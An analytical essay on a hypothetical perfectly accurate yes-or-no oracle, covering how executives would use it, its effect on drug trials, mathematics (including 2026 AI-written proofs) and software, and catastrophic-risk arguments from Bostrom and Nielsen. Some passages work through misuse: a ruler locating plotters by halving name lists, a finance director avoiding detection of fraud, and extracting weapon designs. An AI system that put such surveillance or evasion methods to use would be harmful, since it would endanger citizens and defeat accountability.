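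The oracle would largely remove this obstacle. A firm deciding whether to rent a second warehouse may not know what to do with an 87 per cent chance that sales will double, but it can easily plan for a "yes". The minister's staff would also no longer have to explain what a probability means.

Other obstacles would remain. Spokojny expects decision-makers to resist forecasters who judge their policies, because this threatens their authority, and to pick the forecasts that support what they already believe. A perfect oracle would make this selective use of forecasts more effective. A minister could ask whether a reform will create 100,000 jobs and announce the truthful "yes" without asking whether it will also destroy 150,000 others.

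Lack of familiarity can't explain everything either. The former Treasury adviser complains that even organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, struggle to use it in their own decisions. But a commenter mentioned an animal welfare fund that forecasts the results of its grants, and Gooen says that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy does this for most of its grants. Both funders make many similar decisions and can later see how they turned out, which is less true of a head of government deciding on a single reform.

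### Israel in 1973

People have also ignored warnings of war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Brenner uses the attack as an example of a closed mind, because Israel's military intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Zeira believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, so he interpreted the troops gathering along the canal as part of an exercise. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan had secretly warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria was preparing for war, but this changed little.

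An oracle could have answered "If we do not mobilise, will Egypt attack within two weeks?", and nobody could have mistaken a "yes" for an exercise. But someone already certain has little reason to ask, just as the government in the stockpile example gained little from an answer when it thought an outbreak very unlikely. An overconfident official uses the wrong probability to judge whether asking is worthwhile, so he undervalues the answers he most needs. Brenner gives another example from 1941, when senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable.

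A government could avoid this problem by asking the oracle a fixed list of questions every morning, whatever its experts believed. Each answer would take only a few seconds, so officials would not need to argue about which threats were plausible. Somebody would still have to put an Egyptian attack on the list, or ask more generally whether any foreign army would cross the border.

### Whether executives would heed a perfect record

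Defenders of the oracle can reply that none of these cases involved a source that was always right. The market's improvement on the intelligence reports is disputed. So is a well-known claim that amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. IFP finds that the gap in a fair comparison is 10 per cent, which is not statistically significant. Executives may have been sensible not to reorganise their work around such sources. An oracle that had answered hundreds of public questions without a mistake would be much harder to dismiss.

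A sceptic would not need many correct answers to be convinced. Suppose she initially thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the machine is a perfect oracle, and that otherwise it is guessing. If she tests it on questions where a guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, each correct answer doubles the odds that it is perfect. The odds are about even after ten correct answers and about 1,000 to 1 in its favour after 20. If she suspects instead that the machine is a forecasting system that is right 90 per cent of the time, each correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, so she needs 66 to reach even odds and about 130 to reach 1,000 to 1.

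A public record can include only answers that somebody can check, so the oracle could have a perfect record on elections and harvests but no record on policies that governments rejected on its advice. Small experiments could help test its answers about what a policy would do. A government could ask, for each of 100 towns, whether employment would exceed 60 per cent with a wage subsidy and whether it would without one, then draw lots to decide which towns receive the subsidy. In each town, one of the two answers could then be checked. Because the draw decided which one, 100 correct answers would be good evidence that the other 100 were correct too.

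Events in Israel offer some support for the view that leaders heed a trusted source. Early on 6 October, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on a warning from Ashraf Marwan that war would begin that day. Marwan was a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser and one of the Mossad's most valued agents. Within hours, Meir approved a large mobilisation. Marwan's reputation was probably not the only reason, because the Soviet Union had just evacuated its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. Meir accepted the warning but still had to weigh the military advantage of attacking first against the diplomatic harm. She decided against it, partly because she feared losing American support.

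In a less encouraging case from September 1944, decoded German messages placed two armoured divisions near the Dutch town of Arnhem, where the Allies were about to land airborne troops. The Allies knew that decoded messages were an excellent source, but their commanders went ahead, partly because they thought the divisions were too battered to matter. The landing failed. An oracle could have told them whether the troops would hold the bridge at Arnhem, which would have left less room for wishful thinking than the divisions' location did.

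The people in these cases received a warning, but an executive who knows that the oracle is always right may prefer not to ask it. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, students could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the students did not know which choice was better for the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 per cent did not click.

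Students dividing a few dollars are in a very different position from ministers, but ministers have stronger reasons to avoid knowing. If a public oracle answers that a bridge is unsafe, the transport minister has to close it or explain why she did not. If she never asks and the bridge collapses, she can truthfully say that nobody warned her. Because a perfect record would make the oracle's answers harder to ignore, ministers would be less willing to ask some questions. The remedy is to let other people ask them, such as opposition parties, auditors or the public.

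### Degrees of handing over a decision

An executive who trusts the oracle more than herself could also let it do more than answer her questions. Gooen extends Bostrom's list of oracles, genies and sovereigns with two kinds of system that only provide information, informers and controllers. An informer selects information and sends it to its user without being asked, as a phone does when it suggests silencing calls during dinner. A controller makes such good suggestions about nearly everything its user does that she can expect to do worse whenever she departs from them. It has no formal power, but Gooen thinks it would effectively control users who trusted it enough.

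He also points out that it is easy to turn an oracle into one of the others. A simple program could ask it every minute what the most important thing to know is, and whether it is worth the user's attention. With a yes-or-no oracle, a clerk could ask each morning:

> Is there a true statement of at most 200 characters that, if the head of government read it today, would lead her to save at least 100 lives this year?

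If the answer is "yes", the clerk can extract the statement within a few hours. This would greatly help officials who do not know which risks to look at. Whoever wrote the clerk's question would also be deciding what the head of government hears about. If the question mentioned lives but not jobs, the clerk would never tell her about a factory closure.

The clerk would turn the oracle into a controller by asking, for every document on her desk, whether signing it would serve her stated goals better than not signing it. She could refuse to follow the answer, but she would then do worse by her own standard. Her main remaining job would be to state the goals. If she left out clean air, hundreds of her decisions could make the air dirtier before she noticed.

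Gooen expects people to hand over more decisions as their trust in a system grows relative to their trust in themselves, and expects competition to make some do it quickly even if it is risky. For example, two rival airlines might each have an oracle. If one lets its managers debate every fare for a week while the other follows the oracle's answer at once, the first will lose customers whenever its managers get a fare wrong or take too long. An airline's owners may be content to let an oracle decide, since they mostly agree that they want profit. Citizens disagree about what a government should aim for, so a government needs to settle much more before it hands over decisions in the same way.

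### Better decisions for whom

Under Good's theorem, free information improves decisions by the standards of the person who makes them, whether or not those standards are decent. Suppose a finance director could gain 10 million euros by inventing sales, but would pay a penalty of 100 million if caught. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the fraud has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 million euros, so even an unscrupulous director would not commit it.

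With a secret oracle, he can ask, "If I do this, will anyone find out?" He commits the fraud only if the answer is "no", which happens 80 per cent of the time, and gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 million on average. Raising the penalty to a billion would not deter him, because he would never have to pay it. By the same measure we used to value the answer about the drug stockpile, the oracle has improved his decision, but his shareholders are worse off.

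Rulers could misuse the oracle more dangerously, by asking it who is loyal. Bostrom warned that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended, and his warning applies most clearly here because every answer would be true. Dictators ordinarily have trouble finding out who is loyal, since the people who fear them most have the best reason to pretend. In 1989, East Germany's government fell despite having about 90,000 full-time secret police staff and well over 150,000 informers.

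An oracle would need far fewer people. A ruler could find one plotter among 10 million adults in at most 24 questions by repeatedly halving a list of names. Finding 100 plotters would take about 2,400 questions, or less than seven hours. He would have to define "plotter", but that is easier than defining a good society. He could also ask whether an officer would join a coup if invited, and arrest her before she had considered it.

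Banning certain questions would offer limited protection. If the law forbade questions about loyalty, the ruler could ask whether he would remain in office longer if he dismissed a particular officer. The answer might depend on her competence, but the answers about many officers would reveal much of what he wanted to know. A better rule might require several people with different interests to approve each question, and to record every question for an independent body to inspect. That body could check the record by asking the oracle, "Has anyone asked you a question this month that is missing from this list?"

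Giving other people access would often work better than restricting the holder. If auditors could ask whether a company's accounts overstated its sales by more than a million euros, they could check 5,000 companies in 14 hours. The dishonest finance director would then learn from the oracle that he would be caught. Citizens and journalists could ask whether a minister had taken bribes. They could also ask about their neighbours, so questions about private people would still need some limits.

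These checks depend on institutions that the holder cannot replace at will. An auditor needs a court that will act on the findings, and the court needs police who will obey it. A ruler with sole control of the oracle could ask whether each candidate for judge would rule against him before making an appointment.

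## Whether the oracle would speed up technological progress

The argument that the oracle would speed up technological progress also assumes that not knowing what will work is the main thing holding research back. If that is true, the oracle's most useful answer to a researcher would often be "no", because the researcher could then drop work that was going to fail.

The oracle would bring a product sooner only if failed attempts would otherwise have come before the successful one. Suppose an engineer has ten ideas for a better battery. Each takes a year to try, and exactly one will work. If she tries them one at a time in random order, success will take five and a half years on average. With the oracle, she can find the right idea in at most four questions and have her battery after one year. A large firm could instead have ten teams try all ten ideas at once, and would have the battery after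 a year even without the oracle. The oracle would save the firm money or free nine teams for other projects, but the battery would not arrive any sooner.

### Drug development

Drug companies mostly work like the large firm, testing many candidates at once. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. An industry study led by the American trade association BIO gives these averages for 2011 to 2020:

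| Stage | Length (years) | Candidates that pass | Starting the stage, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% | 1,000 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% | 520 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% | 150 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% | 87 |

Only 79 of the 1,000 win approval, so companies test almost 12 failures for every success.

Before testing a compound in people, a company could ask the oracle, "If we put this compound through the usual trials, would the regulator approve it within 15 years?" Suppose the three trial phases cost 5, 20 and 100 million euros per candidate. Testing all 1,000 candidates would cost about 30 billion euros, or 385 million for each approved drug. Testing only the 79 that would be approved would cost about 10 billion, or 125 million each. The same budget would pay for three times as many drugs, provided that chemists could find enough good candidates.

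A patient waiting for one particular drug would notice much less difference. The drug would still take ten and a half years to get through trials and review, because the drugs that fail are tested in parallel with it, so skipping them wouldn't speed it up. The company could ask the oracle further questions to design a smaller trial. If the oracle identified patients who benefit twice as much as average, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients to show the effect. But a trial that measures survival after five years would still take five years, and doctors might then need the oracle to tell them which of their own patients to treat.

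If regulators accepted the oracle's answers as evidence in place of Phases 2 and 3, the average drug would take 3.6 years instead of 10.5. The company would have to ask about patients instead of approval, though, with a question such as "Would this dose cure at least 60 per cent of adults with the disease and kill fewer than one in 10,000?" If the regulator approved whatever the oracle said it would approve, both answers would be self-fulfilling, and neither would show whether the drug worked.

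A "no" can also lead a company to abandon a valuable drug. In the early 1990s, Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart. The results were disappointing, but some of the men in the trials reported erections, and Pfizer went on to sell the drug as Viagra. If Pfizer had first asked the oracle whether sildenafil would win approval for angina, it would have heard "no" and might never have given the drug to those men. A company would do better to ask whether a compound would win approval for any use.

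### Better tests and more tests

The history of the drug industry gives some support to the premise that ignorance is what holds research back. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, although the tools improved enormously. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. If progress depended mainly on trying more things faster, drugs should have become cheaper to develop.

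Their explanation concerns the quality of the tests that decide which candidates go forward. Suppose a collection of molecules contains one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones. A test that passes half the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones improves the ratio of good to bad tenfold. After three such tests, if their errors are independent, half the remaining molecules are good. If each test passes 10 per cent of the bad ones, the ratio improves only fivefold per test, and three tests leave eight bad candidates for every good one. An oracle asked whether each molecule is good would pass no bad ones.

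In Scannell and Bosley's model, each drug candidate has two scores, one on a laboratory test and one for how well it would work in people. The correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. Over much of the range they examine, raising this correlation by 0.1 improves the company's choices more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation is very low, more screening hardly helps, because the top scorers on the test are not much better than the rest at treating patients.

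Some of their results show how far ordinary tests are from an oracle. They assume that one candidate in ten is good and that each test passes the top tenth:

| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened for each good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.3 | about 739 |

Even after the four weak tests, about half the candidates that pass are bad. The oracle is equivalent to a single test with a correlation of 1. It would never pass a bad candidate, and because one in ten is good, it would need about ten candidates to find each good one.

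This is a mathematical model, and Scannell and Bosley call the explanation they base on it a hypothesis. They suggest that good tests lead to good treatments, after which companies move on to diseases that have only poor tests. They conclude that how quickly scientists create valid tests may be the main limit on the productivity of drug research. If so, an oracle would remove that limit for every disease at once.

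An oracle is also more useful to researchers if their own guesses are poor. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked experts in language processing which of two research ideas would do better when tested. The experts were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss, and an AI system trained for the task was right 64 per cent of the time. The system did about equally well on unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one genuine and one with its result altered. The neuroscientists picked the genuine one 63 per cent of the time, and language models 81 per cent.

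However, both studies used pairs of plausible-looking ideas or results. Researchers discard many worse ideas without help, so their everyday judgement is probably better than these figures suggest.

### Thinking up the theorem

Mathematical research doesn't require patients or factories, so an oracle might seem most useful there. An online dialogue presents a sceptical argument about this, using the example of a machine that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. One speaker suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis and expects the machine to take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years.

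The other speaker, who works on the theory of AI, agrees that some fields would be decades ahead if they had always had the oracle, but says his own would be ahead by a week or a month. By the time he and his colleagues know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always know whether it is true. They spend most of their time thinking up theorems, which the oracle doesn't do.

If he is right, how much a field gains depends on how its researchers divide their time between formulating questions and answering them. Number theorists have a long list of precise conjectures and could start asking at once, while researchers who are still looking for the right definitions would have little to ask. Similarly, an engineering firm with 500 candidate alloys could use the oracle immediately, but one that vaguely wants "better materials" would first have to work out what it means by that.

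The argument is much weaker against a yes-or-no oracle that answers every well-posed question. The theorist could ask, "Is there a definition of at most 500 characters that would lead most of my colleagues to abandon the current one within a year of reading it?" If the answer is "yes", he can extract the definition in about 4,000 questions, or 11 hours. His colleagues might be enthusiastic about a bad definition, so he would still face the familiar problem of specifying exactly what he wants.

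A similar reply applies to an example in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by a mathematician. Patients used to lie in an MRI scanner for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers developed compressed sensing, a mathematical method for reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary. The mathematician attributes this partly to asking the right questions, and doubts that current AI models could have done so. But a hospital manager who knew no mathematics, like the doctor in 1800 who knew nothing of bacteria, could have asked the oracle about the result she wanted: could a computer program let the existing scanner produce equally sharp images in a quarter of the time?

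### What 722 manuscripts changed

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of results. For mathematicians, this was something like receiving a large batch of oracle answers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

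Some of the model's answers were wrong, so it was not an oracle. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. These made up about 42 per cent of the main results according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and about a third according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

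The release supports the claim that some fields would advance rapidly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the release day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working to prove for as long as he had known her. Another settles a question about quantum computers that had interested him since 1998.

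The Unique Games Conjecture also shows how a proof can act as a "no" that ends failing work. If the conjecture is true, then for a range of optimisation problems, no fast method can find answers even slightly better than a standard technique's, unless every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. Programmers who were trying to beat that technique can work on something else. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the conjecture, so the answer was news to them.

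Three weeks later, OpenAI claimed a result with the opposite effect, an AI model's proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, implies that certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Computer scientists had treated it as almost settled and used it in hundreds of papers to argue that fast methods for other problems don't exist. The proof would reopen those cases. But SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* expects no immediate practical effect, because a method can beat exponential time and still be too slow to be useful.

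Several other results are also far from practical use. One manuscript gives a method for multiplying large numbers that breaks a barrier from the 1960s. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers used to grow like n log n, and the new method raises the logarithm to a power of about 0.9999999999999. Even for numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, that exponent would reduce the work by less than a billionth.

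Another result, which answers a question that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, shows that a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it can consult a suitable black box. This could matter for problems such as decoding the radiation from a black hole, but only if someone could construct the box efficiently, and the manuscript doesn't include a method for doing so. Extracting the box from a yes-or-no oracle would not help in general, because describing an arbitrary operation on 50 quantum bits would take about 10^30 bits.

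A correct answer to a famous question may not change what anyone does. In November, a committee of five physicists accepted another of the model's proofs, which shows that Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work. They already relied on the theory because its predictions closely match experiments. By the measure used for the drug stockpile, the answer is worth little to them because it changes none of their choices.

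On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the dialogue's example, with the help of the company's model Claude. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. If it is, many results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis will become theorems. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says the proof has no immediate practical applications.

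These cases weakly support the sceptic's doubts about usefulness. Only weeks had passed, and some mathematical results have found uses decades later. The problems were also of interest to mathematicians, while someone who wanted better technology would ask an oracle about batteries rather than the Riemann hypothesis.

There is also some evidence that AI systems can think up questions themselves. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, had come up with some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, an AI system can do work that an oracle, which only answers questions, cannot.

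### When proving is no longer the slow part

After the release, reading the proofs slowed mathematicians down. The day after publication, Aaronson wrote that almost no human had understood any of them yet. Moshkovitz could not read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without help from AI. She thought it used an entirely new and bizarre construction, and that a more natural proof might still exist. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof had checked that its Lean version stated the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages in ordinary mathematical language.

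Checking proofs, another slow part of mathematics, was speeding up at the same time. In early September, a group of AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check. By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine, the company could do it in 30 hours. A start-up then translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

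Expecting an answer can also change how people work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result amid rumours that an AI system had proved the Unique Games conjecture. Researchers with an oracle would face this pressure every day. Some would hurry, and others might not begin a five-year project that somebody could replace with an afternoon of questions.

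A simple formula shows how much the remaining steps matter. If a project takes time T and the oracle removes a share s of it, the project takes (1 − s)T. The same people can then complete projects faster by a factor of

> 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of the time removed | Increase in speed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

Most of the speedup comes from eliminating the last few hours of work. Eliminating 60% of the hours makes a project 2.5 times faster, and going from 90% to 99% makes it another ten times faster. An oracle that answered every scientific question but left a tenth of the work to builders and officials could therefore speed up a project at most tenfold.

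In the drug example, s depends on whether one counts cost or time. The oracle removes about 68 per cent of the cost of trials, so the budget pays for three times as many drugs. It removes almost none of the time a successful drug takes if regulators insist on the usual trials. If they accept the oracle's answers in place of Phases 2 and 3, s is 6.9/10.5, or about 0.66, and each drug arrives almost three times as fast.

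### Code that nobody releases

There is recent data from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The developers had adopted up to three kinds of AI tool: the simplest completes a line as the programmer types, the next edits code alongside them, and the most advanced works on a task alone. The researchers matched each developer with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI might by now be using it privately.

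The table shows their estimates for developers who used all three kinds of tool. The last column, calculated with the formula above, is the share of time that tools would have to save to produce the same increase.

| What they counted | Increase | Equivalent share of time removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 0.94 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times | 0.64 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times | 0.60 |
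| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 0.33 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times | 0.23 |

The developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues think that human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, limits the gain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that neither is a good replacement for the other.

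A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Suppose code and human review contribute equally to finished software, and let C be the amount of code and H the amount of review, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

> (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26 per cent, so the first doubling provides most of the possible benefit unless review also speeds up.

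The study is observational, and developers who adopt AI tools may have been about to start something ambitious anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers by their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and they warn that the figures may not carry over to other industries. The measurements end in 2026, when the most advanced tools were still new.

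An oracle would help at a different stage from these tools. Using it to write code would be very slow, because each answer gives only one bit, but it could check a proposed change instantly. A reviewer could ask, "If we merge this change, will it cause any user to lose data within a year?" Such answers would remove much of the work that now delays releases, though the reviewer would still have to decide whether the project needed the change.

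The oracle could not so easily speed up adoption after release. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. A developer with the oracle could ask beforehand whether more than 10,000 people would use an app, and drop it if the answer was "no". This would prevent wasted work, but it would not give people more time to use apps.

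### A century of progress in a decade

A much more optimistic argument appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It concludes that advanced AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument has four main steps:

1. AI systems will come to do almost all the thinking that research requires, and their combined effort will match that of all human researchers.
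2. After that, the AI effort will keep growing much faster than the human effort. Even a conservative estimate has it growing fivefold every year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade, while the number of human researchers grows by 4 per cent a year.
3. A century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. The figure is so high because discoveries become harder to make and because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work.
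4. Experiments and equipment would slow things down, but another tenfold increase in effort would probably make up for this.

An oracle that only answers questions fails at the first step, and therefore at the second. People would still have to decide what to investigate, notice odd results and run laboratories, and at 4 per cent growth a year there would be only 48 per cent more researchers after a decade. If the oracle made each of them ten times as productive from the first day, total effort would rise 15-fold over the decade, far short of 600-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that most new technologies multiply researchers' productivity only once, and that this can't produce self-sustaining progress.

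But the figure of ten is arbitrary, and nobody knows the right one. A researcher who extracts a complete design from the oracle in a week may skip thirty years of work, so the oracle could multiply productivity by hundreds in some fields. The argument from growing AI effort therefore neither supports nor rules out the claim that an oracle would produce a century of progress in a decade.

On the fourth step, the oracle does better than the AI researchers. Forethought acknowledges that some experiments have to follow one another and that human drug trials are hard to speed up, but argues that AI systems could reuse old data, run simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments. The oracle's holder could ask how an experiment would turn out instead of running it. If AI researchers also had an oracle, they could write the questions themselves, and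 neither a shortage of researchers nor slow experiments would hold progress back much.

Forethought also points out that overall progress depends on the average across all fields, not on the slowest one. Even if medicine stood still, there could be a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on thinking advanced far enough. This is a fair point, but the average can rise without much benefit to most people. In the autumn of 2026, several fields of mathematics advanced by what may have been decades, which made no noticeable difference to people with broken hips or expensive heating bills.

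The remaining obstacle is building things, which takes more than thinking and correct answers. The AI argument relies on robots that eventually build factories and more robots. An oracle could help design such robots, but it could not assemble the first one. Solar panels, for example, have fallen more than 200-fold in price per watt since 1976, while the world's installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. An engineer in 1976 with a yes-or-no oracle could have worked out how to make a modern panel within months. She would then have needed purer silicon than her suppliers could make, machines that no workshop had built, and customers for millions of panels. Some of the fall in price came from better designs, which she could have had almost at once, but the rest came from larger factories and cheaper materials, which she would have had to wait for.

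## Whether faster progress would be more dangerous

The slow work of refining materials and building factories also slows weapons development. A country that knows exactly how to make a nuclear bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. An oracle would provide knowledge but not materials, so it would be most dangerous where lack of knowledge is the only obstacle.

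### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent a technology. It has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

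The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could have closed the physics departments or confiscated the glass, but Bostrom expects the secret would have got out anyway and many cities would have been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, governments have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least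 15 per cent of the world's population or more than halves the world's output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

An oracle could settle the matter if its holder replaced "extremely likely" with a number, such as 90 per cent, and specified how much policing and cooperation would count as a change. A "no" would be a great relief. A "yes" would not reveal which technology is the dangerous one, but anyone with access to the oracle could find out by asking more questions.

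The danger therefore depends on how many people have access. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the oracle were public, all of them could consult it, rather than the few who could if it belonged to one government.

### Whether the knowledge itself is the danger

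Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a similar argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. It has four steps:

1. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and semiconductors, and also to nuclear weapons.
2. A system that is good at finding useful truths will also find dangerous ones close to them.
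3. Some of these may be "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could end humanity.
4. The basic danger is therefore the power that the knowledge gives, whether people wield it or machines that have escaped their control.

Nielsen argues that superintelligence could be dangerous even if its builders could control it. The yes-or-no oracle is a good test of this argument because it has no goals and so cannot turn against anyone. Someone using it could still extract the design of a weapon, one answer at a time.

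The third step is the least certain, because nobody yet knows a recipe for ruin. Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer many people's feeling that a small effort could not cause such enormous harm. One person can start a fire for nothing, and it can do billions of dollars in damage. In 2014, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fire. The example also shows that a society can live with a cheap means of destruction if it has had time to build defences. Nielsen says that he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite intuitions about recipes for ruin, and that neither can prove his case.

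Nielsen has better evidence that some people would use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would make such groups far more competent, and an oracle open to everyone would do the same.

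In a short exchange under *Asking Precise Questions*, a participant named Nesov says that a machine for solving technical problems would not currently help to save the world but could easily help to destroy it. Another participant replies that it could solve protein folding, model the hot plasma in fusion reactors and design new technology. Nesov agrees that these things would be useful but calls them short-term benefits. He argues that progress makes irreversible mistakes easier, so for anyone who cares most about the distant future, "advanced tech is the enemy". He adds that their disagreement may reflect a real difference in values. In a further reply, someone who appears to be Christiano expects the machine to speed up nearly every field considerably without solving many problems by itself, which Nesov would presumably see as adding danger with little benefit.

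In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky worries about people using powers they could not have invented. Politicians can already launch nuclear weapons they would not know how to design, and he doesn't think physicists would do better in their place. He has little confidence in humans who control superhuman capabilities, though he doesn't think people should give up every technology they don't understand. Someone with an oracle could have a finished design within a day, without the years of development that usually teach people something about how a technology fails.

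Yudkowsky also asks whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and warn its users. The yes-or-no oracle would do neither. One commenter imagines somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that works.

### Asking about the danger first

But the holder can also ask the oracle about dangers. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. They had put the upper limit at 8 megatons. If they had asked an oracle "Will the explosion exceed 8 megatons?", they would have learned in ten seconds that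 this limit was wrong.

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, asked for calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. With an oracle, they would not have had to choose between waiting ten years and risking everyone's lives.

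A correct warning does not help equally with all the dangers that Bostrom describes:

| Danger | Example | Likely effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An accident nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nearly everyone wants to cancel it |
| A weapon anyone can make | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Responsible people avoid it, but others look for it |
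| A weapon that rewards striking first | A way to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can respond | Some governments want it more |
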